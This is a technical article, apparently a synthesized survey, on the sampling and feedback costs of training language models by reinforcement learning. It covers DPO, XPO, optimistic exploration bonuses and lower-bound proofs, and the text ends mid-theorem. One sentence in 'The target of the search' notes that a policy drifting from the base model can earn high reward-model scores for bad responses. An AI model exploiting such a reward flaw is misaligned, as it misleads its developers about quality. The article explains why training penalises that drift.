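# The computational cost of exploration when language models are trained by reinforcement learning from feedback

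## Why training on feedback involves a search, and what the search costs

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a *prompt*, such as a question, it produces a *response* one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error, such a rule is called a *policy*.

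Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pre-training), and then often on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Training on feedback starts from the resulting *base model*. The model now writes its own answers instead of copying examples, and each answer gets a score, the *reward*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards by whether they come from a second model trained on human or machine judgements of quality, a fixed rule (such as whether the final number matches the known answer or the program passes its tests), or another language model acting as a judge. In most cases the score arrives once, after the last token, and every earlier step gets a reward of zero.

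Training then runs in a loop, which *RollPacker* (2025), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, divides into three stages. In the first, the rollout, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch. Next, a scorer assigns each response a reward. Finally, an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more probable, and the loop repeats with the updated model.

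### Responses that never come up

The third stage can use only the responses sampled in the first. In the simplest update rule, the optimiser moves the parameters in the direction that raises each sampled response's probability, by an amount proportional to that response's reward. If every response in the batch scores zero, the update is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. The loop is therefore a search by sampling, and the base model largely determines where the search begins.

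A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that this helps little. If a single draw succeeds with probability s, then n independent draws contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. For s = 10^-6, a thousand draws have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a success, and an even chance takes roughly 693,000 draws. Wu and colleagues also calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that the success probability is below about 0.00037, which is consistent with both one in ten thousand and one in a billion.

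All responses share the same parameters, so reinforcing one of them also changes the probability of others that resemble it. A model that learns to solve easy problems may therefore become more likely to produce correct answers to harder ones. Training can in this way reach responses that were too rare to find by sampling at the start, although the model must first produce some response that earns a reward. Counts of the problems solved in many attempts (pass@k) give mixed evidence on how far this happens in practice.

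### Two bills

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the search by counting two kinds of query separately. A *feedback query* is a request to a human, a verifier or a reward model to score a response, and a *sampling query* is a draw of a response from a model. In their framework, an algorithm has to draw a response before it can have it scored, but it may also inspect a response and discard it unscored, so the number of sampling queries can far exceed the number of feedback queries.

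They argue that feedback is often the tighter constraint, which is clearly true of human judgement, because people are slow and have to be paid. The usual solution is to collect human judgements once and train a reward model to imitate them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that annotators compared responses to 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed. A reward model trained on those comparisons then scored all later responses. Scoring takes little compute because the reward model processes a finished response in one pass, whereas generating the response takes one pass per token. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that scoring takes up a negligible part of the time in a training step. The scarce human labels are now collected at the start of the process, and they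 limit how good the reward model can be.

Lean is a programming language in which a machine can verify every step of a mathematical proof without a human, but the checking is slow. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained a prover with 8 billion parameters and ran 64 Lean checkers in parallel. Scoring 1,024 candidate proofs took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second training step. They cut off each check at 60 seconds and gave no reward to proofs that ran out of time. When they gave the timed-out proofs more time, 58.1% of those that then reached a verdict were valid. Timeouts were few (3.6% of the candidates in one sample), but they denied reward to some correct proofs, which matters when successes are rare. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) suggests that shorter limits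 can help by steering the model towards concise proofs. But of the four limits it compared, the shortest, 5 seconds, gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often overran it and too few earned a reward.

In an experiment by Milikic and colleagues, checking proofs with Lean took 40% of each training step, and generating the proofs and updating the model took the rest. They also used a neural network to predict Lean's result wherever Lean had not finished. This shortened the training step by about 31% and left the share of benchmark problems solved at the first attempt almost unchanged (62.2% against 62.4%). The experiment covered only one prover and one pass through the training data, but it suggests that some of the time spent on formal verification can be saved.

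When feedback comes from an automatic check that takes little computation, such as comparing a final answer with the known one, generating responses takes more computation than checking them. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation, or rollout, can consume 70% of computing resources when responses may run to 16,000 tokens, and that one rollout stage for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four graphics processors, generation took at least half of the training time, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of responses. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the training system has to generate new responses after each update because the policy has changed.

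*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* reports that production systems search for enough positive rewards by drawing large batches, typically about 8,000 responses per step for a 32-billion-parameter model. Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, who continued a single RL run for 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 4,700 processor-days.

*Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) deals with reward models that are reasoning language models and write out an analysis before giving a score. Each feedback query then involves a long generation of its own, and all three stages of the training loop need substantial hardware.

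The number of sampling queries is also only a rough measure of computation, because a response of 100 tokens counts the same as one of 16,000 and the work of updating the model is left out. Foster and colleagues use it as a stand-in because they can prove theorems about it. An algorithm that needs a million samples must run for at least a million steps.

### The target of the search

Maximising reward alone tends to go wrong when the reward is only an approximation of what people want. A reward model is accurate on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that drifts far away can end up with high scores for bad responses. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for departing from the base model. For one prompt, with π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y and r(y) for its reward, the *KL-regularised objective* is

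J(π) = average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the average runs over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the same draws. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare under the base model. The number β sets the price of departure. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one leaves it free to chase reward. Over many prompts, one averages the whole expression.

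This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π_opt(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The best policy, π_opt, gives each response y a probability equal to the base model's probability times exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses drawn from the base model. Solving this formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_base(y)) + β log Z, and substituting that into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

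The policy is impractical to compute directly from the formula because Z is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different responses of just 100 tokens. The rewards in the formula are also unknown until the responses are scored. The formula does precisely describe the target of the search and its distance from the base model.

### How far away the target is

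The *coverage coefficient* measures that distance. It is the largest ratio π_opt(y)/π_base(y) over all prompts and responses. Foster and colleagues interpret it informally as the number of responses one has to draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. They also prove that, up to a cap, it is a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm in their framework needs.

The ratio equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z, by the formula for the optimum. Suppose rewards run from 0 to R_max. Then the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β). Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is also at least 1. The coverage coefficient therefore cannot exceed exp(R_max/β), however poor the base model is.

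For example, suppose a prompt has one correct response, with reward 1, and all other responses have reward 0. The base model gives the correct response probability p = 10^-6. The optimum gives it probability p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β)), and dividing this by p gives the coverage coefficient.

| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the correct response at the optimum | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
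| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.02 | 21,600 |
| 0.0724 | 997,000 | 0.50 | 499,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.998 | 998,000 |

The coefficient can be rewritten as 1 / (p + (1 − p)·exp(−1/β)). The larger term in the denominator dominates, so the coefficient is within a factor of two of the smaller of 1/p and exp(1/β). It therefore depends mainly on the rarity of the response when β is small and on the penalty when β is large.

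Finding the correct response takes a million draws from the base model on average at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The coefficient is 46 times smaller at β = 0.1 because the optimal policy there still answers wrongly 98% of the time. Its objective is only about 0.002 higher than the untouched base model's, compared with 0.31 higher at β = 0.05. Theorems in this field typically guarantee a policy whose objective is within some small ε of the best possible. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the base model in this example already meets that guarantee without any training. The interesting guarantees are those for small β, where a good score requires finding the correct response.

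Real problems usually have many correct responses, since the same solution can be worded in many ways. Wu and colleagues analyze this case (their β is the inverse of the one used here) and find that the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. The example still holds if p is the total probability of all correct responses. A bigger problem with applying the coefficient is that it is a maximum over prompts, so one obscure question that the base model almost never gets right can make it enormous, even if the model does well on everything else. Developers also can't look it up beforehand, because computing it requires knowing the correct responses and their probabilities.

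### Waiting for luck, or looking on purpose

The training loop described so far draws responses from the current policy and scores them. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this *passive exploration*. Random draws give some variety, but no part of the method encourages it. Foster and colleagues put the most popular training methods in this category, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. In the example above, passive exploration first requires an event that happens once in a million draws, and every draw until then uses a feedback query.

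*Active exploration* means choosing responses because their scores would reduce uncertainty. Suppose the reward depends on a few features of a response, such as the proof technique and the lemma it relies on. Once the learner has scored a few dozen proofs by induction, it learns little from another one, but it may learn a lot about proofs by contradiction from scoring just one. An active learner can draw many candidates and submit only the unfamiliar ones for scoring, which requires less feedback but more samples. It can also add a novelty bonus to the training objective, as Xie and colleagues do, but the difficulty then lies in optimizing the altered objective. Neither method helps much if rewards have no structure. When a correct response shares no features with any other, scoring the others doesn't help the learner find it.

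### Learning from comparisons

Human annotators find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either of them a number, so much human feedback comes as pairwise preferences. The standard link between the two kinds of feedback is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward and that an annotator prefers y1 to y2 with probability

exp(r(y1)) / (exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))).

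Under this model, two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Comparisons are thus noisier than a verifier that returns the true reward. In the one-in-a-million example, an annotator who behaved like this model would reject the correct response in about a quarter of its comparisons with a wrong one. Comparisons also depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the preferences. This is harmless, because the same constant cancels in the formula for the optimal policy.

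*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, exploits that cancellation. The earlier approach trained a reward model on the comparisons and then ran RL against it. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the expression for the reward in terms of the optimal policy, β log(π_opt(y)/π_base(y)) + β log Z, and inserted it into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the intractable Z drops out. What is left gives the probability of each human preference in terms of the policy itself, and one can fit the policy to the preferences directly. The procedure is short:

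1. Draw two responses to each prompt from the base model.
2. Ask annotators which of the two they prefer.
3. Adjust the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. In effect this raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, both measured against the base model, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

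The third step involves no sampling, which is a large part of DPO's appeal. The drawback is that all the exploration happens in the first step, before any learning. If that step produced no good response, the data contain no evidence that one exists.

*Online DPO* repeats the cycle, so that later samples come from a better policy:

1. Fit the policy to all the comparisons collected so far, using DPO.
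2. Take a new prompt and draw two responses from this updated policy.
3. Have them compared, add the result to the data, and return to the first step.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which a language model makes the comparisons, because asking humans at every round would cost too much. Foster and colleagues use a variant with numerical rewards, which fits the policy so that the reward difference it implies between two responses matches the observed difference. Each round draws two responses and scores both, so the number of responses generated always equals the number scored.

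Online DPO explores passively. In the one-in-a-million example, every early round of the numerical variant returns two wrong responses with reward 0. The observed difference in reward is zero, which matches the difference the base model already implies, so the fit leaves the policy unchanged. On average, the correct response first appears after about half a million rounds, by which time the learner has sampled and scored about a million responses.

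## Proofs of how much feedback is needed

The proofs in this section count the scores or comparisons a learner must collect before it can output a policy whose KL-regularised objective is within ε of the best possible. They put no limit on how much the learner computes between queries. Some theorems give the number of queries directly. Others bound the *regret*, which is the sum over all training rounds of the gap between the best objective and the current policy's. If the regret after T rounds grows like √T, the average gap shrinks like 1/√T, and reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

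### Two responses are enough to defeat online DPO

Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can need exponentially many comparisons, using an example small enough to check by hand. The example has one prompt and two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a mediocre one with reward 1/2. The base model gives the good response with probability exp(−1/(8β)) and otherwise gives the mediocre one. The learner only has to choose between two policies, the base model and the optimal policy.

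In the first round, online DPO draws two responses from the base model, and both are almost certainly the mediocre one, so the annotator compares a response with itself. Every policy implies a reward difference of zero between two copies of the same response, so the comparison adds log 2 to the DPO loss under any policy. The two candidate policies therefore fit the data equally well, and online DPO may keep the base model, in which case the next round starts where the first one did. With probability of about 37%, this continues for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, and the policy's objective stays at least 1/8 below the optimum throughout.

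The formula gives only about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The argument depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. A tie-breaking rule that favoured the other policy would succeed at once, and the remedy described below is in effect such a rule.

Foster and colleagues restate the result in general form. Up to constants, online DPO can need at least

min{coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β)}

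feedback queries. In the two-response example the coverage coefficient is the smaller of the two, at about exp(1/(8β)). Xie and colleagues note that the same example defeats ordinary DPO, which collects all its comparisons at the start, and the variant that draws a large batch from each successive policy.

The KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single response, but it doesn't ensure enough exploration. At the optimum, each response's probability is at least its base probability times exp(−R_max/β). If the base model almost never writes the good response, a policy close to it almost never does either, and lowering β only weakens the guarantee. The example has just two responses, and a couple of hundred comparisons between them would show which is better. Online DPO needs an exponential amount of feedback because it has no mechanism for seeking out that comparison.

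### A bonus for untried responses

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO), the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO in two places. Each round compares one response from the current policy with one from the base model, instead of two from the current policy. The next policy is then the one that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ( β log[π(y_win)/π_base(y_win)] − β log[π(y_lose)/π_base(y_lose)] ).

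Both sums run over the rounds so far. In each round, ỹ is the base model's response, y_win is the response the annotator preferred, and y_lose is the other response. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts a difference in reward into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, which makes the policy's implied rewards agree with the recorded preferences. The first sum is the bonus, and α sets its strength. Read literally, the bonus penalizes the policy for giving probability to responses that the base model already produces. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability the policy takes away from those responses must go to others.

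Its connection with optimism comes from the formula for the optimal policy. Any policy π is optimal for some reward function r_π. Write V_π for the best objective attainable under that function, which is the β log Z of the previous section. Then

log π(ỹ) = log π_base(ỹ) + (r_π(ỹ) − V_π)/β.

The learner cannot change the first term on the right. To make the left side small, it must choose a reward function under which the best attainable value V_π is far above the reward of the base model's typical response. Among the reward functions that explain the comparisons about equally well, the bonus therefore selects one that assigns high rewards to responses not yet tried. If those rewards are accurate, the new policy earns a high reward, and if they are too high, the new policy's responses lose their comparisons and the DPO loss rules the reward function out.

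In the two-response example, the first comparison again leaves the DPO loss tied, but the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy because that policy gives the mediocre response less probability. From the second round on, XPO tries the good response in almost every comparison.

The guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found in T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

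(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and V_max limits how large a reward difference from the base model those policies can imply. C is the *coverability* of the class. It is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy in the class gives a response and that response's probability under a single reference distribution, chosen to make this largest ratio as small as possible. The algorithm doesn't need to be given that distribution. In the two-response example, a distribution that gives each response probability 1/2 shows that the coverability is at most 2, whereas the coverage coefficient, which uses the base model as the reference, is exponentially large. The proof splits the shortfall into an error in the estimated best value, which the bonus controls, and an error in predicted rewards,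 which the DPO loss controls. Coverability limits how often the predicted rewards can be badly wrong on new responses.

The cleanest form of the result is for *linear softmax policies*,

π_θ(y) proportional to π_base(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β),

where φ(y) is a fixed list of d numerical features of the response, θ is a list of d weights and ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the weighted sum. Foster and colleagues point out that the class includes language models in which training changes only the last layer. For such policies and numerical rewards, they give XPO's feedback cost as about d²/ε², whatever the coverage coefficient. One factor of d reflects the number of independent directions in which a new response can differ from the old ones, and the other reflects the size of the class.

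The bound does not depend on coverage, but it can still be large. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is about 1.7 billion. Ignoring constants, a bound of that size improves on sampling until a good response appears by chance only when such a response is rarer than about one in a billion. The theorem also assumes that the optimal policy belongs to the class, which for linear softmax policies means roughly that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Nobody knows whether this holds for the features of an actual language model.

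Xie and colleagues also ran XPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds with large batches, but the results at best weakly support the theory. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat responses, XPO won 29.4% of comparisons, and the same procedure without the bonus won 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the figures were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can move these scores by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain. The implementation also departed from the scheme in the main theorem by drawing both responses from the current policy, and it set the bonus to zero in the third round.

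### Related methods

Two other groups published similar bonuses at almost the same time. Cen and colleagues proposed *value-incentivised preference optimisation* (VPO), which Li and Yan (2025) describe in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. VPO draws two responses from the current policy and has them compared. It then fits a reward function that maximises the likelihood of all comparisons so far plus α times the best objective attainable under that function. Raising every reward equally would increase this bonus without affecting the fit, so VPO subtracts the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy*. Zhang and colleagues' method, *self-exploring language models* (SELM), adds a similar bonus directly to the DPO loss. Li and Yan treat XPO and SELM as versions of VPO that use the base model for calibration.

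The three differ more in their theoretical guarantees. According to Xie and colleagues, Cen and colleagues' guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features and, unlike XPO's, depends exponentially on the regularisation parameter. They also report that Zhang and colleagues' paper gave no bound on the number of samples.

Li and Yan show that an optimistic bonus can be harmful when the sampling does not match it. Their example has three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The base model gives each of them probability 1/3, and the calibration policy puts more than half its weight on the good response. The first comparison leaves out the good response with probability 4/9. When that happens, VPO has no data on how the good response compares with the bad ones. Its optimistic bonus then favours the bad ones and cuts the good response's probability to less than exp(−R_max/β).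 Each later round compares the two bad responses with each other, which provides no information about the good one. With probability at least 0.16, VPO's objective stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for ½·exp(R_max/β) rounds, which is more than 200 million rounds for R_max = 1 and β = 0.05.

Drawing one response from the base model, as XPO does, avoids this failure. Xie and colleagues had warned that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail even when the base model has good coverage.

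Developers often already own a large set of old comparisons. The method in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps XPO's objective, but in each round it fits the policy to the new comparisons together with a random batch of old ones. Theory for purely offline training requires the old data to resemble what an optimal policy would produce. Bose and colleagues drop that requirement and claim that even data too poor for any offline method can reduce the number of new queries. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that the combination does better than lower bounds on purely online and purely offline learning. The result matters most where old comparisons are easy to obtain and new ones need a person.

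### Faster rates from the penalty

The 1/ε² in XPO's guarantee is the usual price of estimating averages from noisy data, since halving the error takes four times as many observations. With a KL penalty one can do better. The previous section showed that a policy's objective falls short of the optimum by β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Suppose the learner computes its policy from estimated rewards that are off by Δ(y). When these errors are small compared with β, the divergence is about the variance of Δ divided by 2β², so the shortfall is about

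variance of Δ / (2β).

With the penalty, the shortfall depends on the square of the error in the estimated rewards. The squared error is typically around d/n for n observations and d features, so reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of d/(βε) queries. Without the penalty, a small error in the rewards can make the learner switch entirely from the best response to a slightly worse one. The shortfall is then proportional to the error itself, and reaching ε takes on the order of d/ε² queries.

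For β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 1/(βε) is 2,000 and 1/ε² is 10,000. The advantage of 1/(βε) disappears once β is as small as ε, and exploration is most needed when β is small.

The calculation assumes that the learner has data about the responses its policy will produce. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that uses optimism to collect such data. They prove that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which corresponds to the faster rate. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) obtains regret of the same order for a wider family of penalties.

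A run of later papers asks whether optimism is needed at all. *Greedy sampling* means fitting a reward function, computing the KL-regularised optimum for it and drawing the next responses from that policy, with no bonus. This is passive exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that it too has logarithmic regret, at the cost of an extra factor of exp(1/β). Both this bound and Zhao and colleagues' also contain the *eluder dimension*, a measure of how often new responses can surprise a learner that has fitted all the old ones. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes it for pairwise preferences and arrives at a regret of order

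(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions.

"Provably efficient" in these results refers to the growth with T. At β = 0.05, the factor exp(2/β) is about 2 × 10^17. This exponential factor arises because the greedy policy explores only through the penalty, which keeps a response's probability from falling to zero relative to the base model. The theorems are therefore consistent with the two-response example. Passive exploration eventually succeeds, and may do so quickly at moderate β with a good base model, but the guarantee is not very informative for small β.

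*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and proves, under conditions that include bounded rewards, that the total regret of a greedy method never exceeds a fixed constant. The constant depends on how quickly comparisons rule out wrong reward functions in the class being considered, and it can be very large. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) treats preferences that need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its bounds assume *feature diversity*, which roughly means that the responses vary enough in every direction of the feature space. The paper says this assumption may be restrictive for training on human feedback. When it holds, the algorithm has much less exploring to do because the responses already vary in every direction.

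### The price of pairwise preferences

XPO's guarantee contains a factor exp(2R_max) that doesn't depend on β or the base model. The corresponding bound on the number of queries needed for a given shortfall contains the square of this factor, exp(4R_max), which is about 55 for R_max = 1 and more than 10^17 for R_max = 10. Xie and colleagues considered such an exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had one.

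A learner gains little information from a comparison when one response is far better than the other. Suppose a poor response has reward 0 and two good ones have rewards 9 and 10. The poor response beats the one with reward 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons and the one with reward 10 about once in 22,000. A learner that only compares good responses with the poor one needs tens of thousands of comparisons to discover which good response is better. Comparing the two good responses directly takes a few dozen, since the better one wins 73% of the time.

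Large reward ranges can arise from ordinary questions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, observe that when a question has only one correct answer, annotators will almost always prefer it, and the Bradley–Terry model needs a large difference in reward to represent that near-certainty. They also argue that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of the algorithms, not just loose analysis. Li and Yan later proved a version of this. In their second example, the base model almost always gives a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards R_max and R_max − 2. If an algorithm compares each new response with one from the base model, as XPO does, its policy stays short of the optimum for the smaller of ½·exp(R_max) and κ rounds, where 1/κ is the base model's probability of giving each rare response.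 The theorem guarantees only a shortfall of 0.01 with probability 1/64, so it shows that the problem exists but not that it is usually severe.

Chen and colleagues address this by repeatedly improving the policy that the trained policy is compared against. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. Within a stage, one response in each comparison comes from the policy being trained and the other from a fixed *sampler*, initially the base model. The bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating the sampler, whereas XPO's bonus rewards a high predicted value. At the end of the stage, the trained policy becomes the new sampler. While the sampler is still far below the best response, if a policy beats it nearly as often as the best response would, that policy's reward must exceed the sampler's by at least a constant amount. About R_max stages are therefore enough to bring the sampler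 close to the best response. From then on, the comparisons are between responses of similar quality, and the shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times the shortfall in the probability of winning.

The resulting bound on the number of samples, up to logarithms, is

d · R_max^7 · log|R| / ε²,

with |R| the number of candidate reward functions. At R_max = 10 the seventh power is 10 million, which is large but far below 10^17. The main theorem assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is itself linear in d known features, though an appendix extends it to more general classes. It also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so the penalty all but vanishes, and Chen and colleagues accordingly measure plain reward without the KL term. The base model enters through the divergence between it and the best policy, which they assume is moderate. That is a mild condition, because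 a best response with base probability of one in a million contributes a divergence of only about 14.

The SE-POPO experiments again used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator. On prompts like those used in training, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. A separate test supports the reasoning about opponents a little more directly. After the third round, a version of DPO that drew both responses from the current policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, against 89.4% for a version that drew one of them from the starting model. These differences are small, and three rounds on chat prompts hardly test the theory's predictions about responses that are very rare or much better than the others.

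*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that followed the same route, controlling regret in preferences instead of rewards. Li and Yan keep β fixed and the KL term in the objective. Their method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and uses the current policy to calibrate the next reward fit. The regret is of order

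κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in R_max, log T and the number of possible responses. Here κ limits how heavily the base model may favour a response that people clearly think worse. For β = 0.02 even κ = 10^6 contributes a factor of only 1.3, and the exponent of T is 0.505, barely above that of √T. At β = 1 the exponent is 2/3. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowing of this kind is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factors. Their proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the polynomial dependence on the length of that list makes the bound useless for text, where the list is astronomically long.

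### No bound on running time

All these theorems assume that the learner can carry out the optimisation its algorithm requires. For DPO with linear softmax policies this is reasonable. The normalising constants cancel in each comparison and leave a weighted sum of feature differences inside the loss. This makes the loss convex, so a search that always moves downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. XPO's bonus contains log π(ỹ) on its own, so the normalising constant stays and the term to be minimised is concave. The combined objective can then have many false minima. Xie and colleagues say that it becomes convex when β is at least about as large as R_max, but the bonus is least needed when β is that large. They expect the objective to get harder to minimise as β approaches zero.

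Foster and colleagues note that nobody knows how to minimise XPO's objective in polynomial time for linear softmax policies, even when there are few possible responses. The experiments show that gradient descent runs on it without difficulty, but the guarantee applies only to the true minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. Several other methods with good bounds on how much feedback they need, including those of Ye and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, go through every possible response. Chen and colleagues point out that the experiments in those papers often used simpler heuristic versions.

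SE-POPO's full objective needs new responses from the policy at every gradient step. Generating them was so slow that Chen and colleagues dropped the term that required them. They prove that the reduced version keeps essentially the same bound when β is very small. The annotator does not have to score the extra responses, so they would not appear in a count of feedback queries.

Greedy sampling avoids the difficult optimisation, but the amount of feedback it needs includes a factor exponential in 1/β. XPO avoids that factor but leaves the optimisation unsolved. Foster and colleagues later proved that no method of XPO's type can, in general, both run fast and use little feedback. They also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that avoids this limitation by drawing many extra responses from the base model.

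## Proofs of how much sampling and computing time cannot be avoided

For most problems of practical interest, nobody knows how to prove that every algorithm must be slow. Theorists instead either restrict the information an algorithm can access and count the queries it must make, or assume that a well-studied problem is hard and show that a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly. Foster and colleagues use the first approach to prove their lower bound on sampling and the second to prove their result about methods like XPO.

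### What the learner can see

In their framework, the learner knows the possible prompts, the possible responses and the set of allowed parameters θ for a linear softmax policy. It does not know the base model's probabilities or the features φ(y) of any response. To find out about them it has to send requests to a *sampling oracle*, an imaginary device that answers one request at a time. There are two versions:

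- The *weak oracle* takes a prompt and returns one response drawn from the base model, along with that response's features.
- The *strong oracle* takes a prompt and a parameter θ, and returns one response drawn from the policy π_θ, along with its features. Setting θ to zero gives the base model, so the strong oracle can do everything the weak one can.

The framework counts only draws and scores, and any calculation in between is free.

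Neither oracle returns the probability of its response. Online DPO can still run with the strong oracle, because its loss for linear softmax policies depends only on differences in features.

The weak oracle fairly describes an ordinary language model, which can always produce another response to a prompt. The strong oracle may be more than any real system can offer. Reweighting whole responses by a score of the finished text can produce a policy with no simple token-by-token form, and drawing a single response from such a policy could take a great deal of computation, yet the framework counts it as one query. A lower bound is therefore more convincing if it holds even for learners with access to the strong oracle.

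### An earlier count for models that train on their own output

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had already counted samples in this way for a problem with no outside feedback. They study *sharpening*, which means training a model to give most of its probability to the base model's most probable response. The difficulty is computational, because computing the probability of a given response is easy but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. A fast method for finding it would therefore also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

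Their learner draws N responses from the base model for each of n prompts and pays n·N queries. Unlike the oracles above, theirs reveals the exact probability of every response drawn. Their coverage coefficient C is the average over prompts of 1/π_base(y_top), where y_top is the most probable response. They prove that there are classes of models Π for which a learner needs at least on the order of

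C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

queries to produce a policy that gives y_top more than half the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The threshold of one half is a natural one, because above it a system can recover y_top just by picking the most probable token at every step.

A simple method comes close to this bound by drawing many responses per prompt, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning the model on the results. But Huang and colleagues describe two methods that do better than the bound. One varies the number of draws from prompt to prompt, which improves the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε. The other is a version of XPO that draws from the policies it is training as well as from the base model, and its sample count depends on the structure of the policy class instead of on C. The theorem covers neither kind of sampling, so neither method contradicts it.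 The strong oracle of Foster and colleagues allows draws from every policy in the class, so their lower bound also covers learners that draw from the policies they are training.

### One hidden response

Their theorem concerns problems with d features, rewards between 0 and 1 and parameters θ of length at most 1. Suppose an algorithm comes within 1/4 of the best possible objective, with probability at least 3/4, on every such problem with at most |Y| responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C*. Then either it uses at least |Y|/8 feedback queries, or its number of sampling queries is at least on the order of

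min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C* }.

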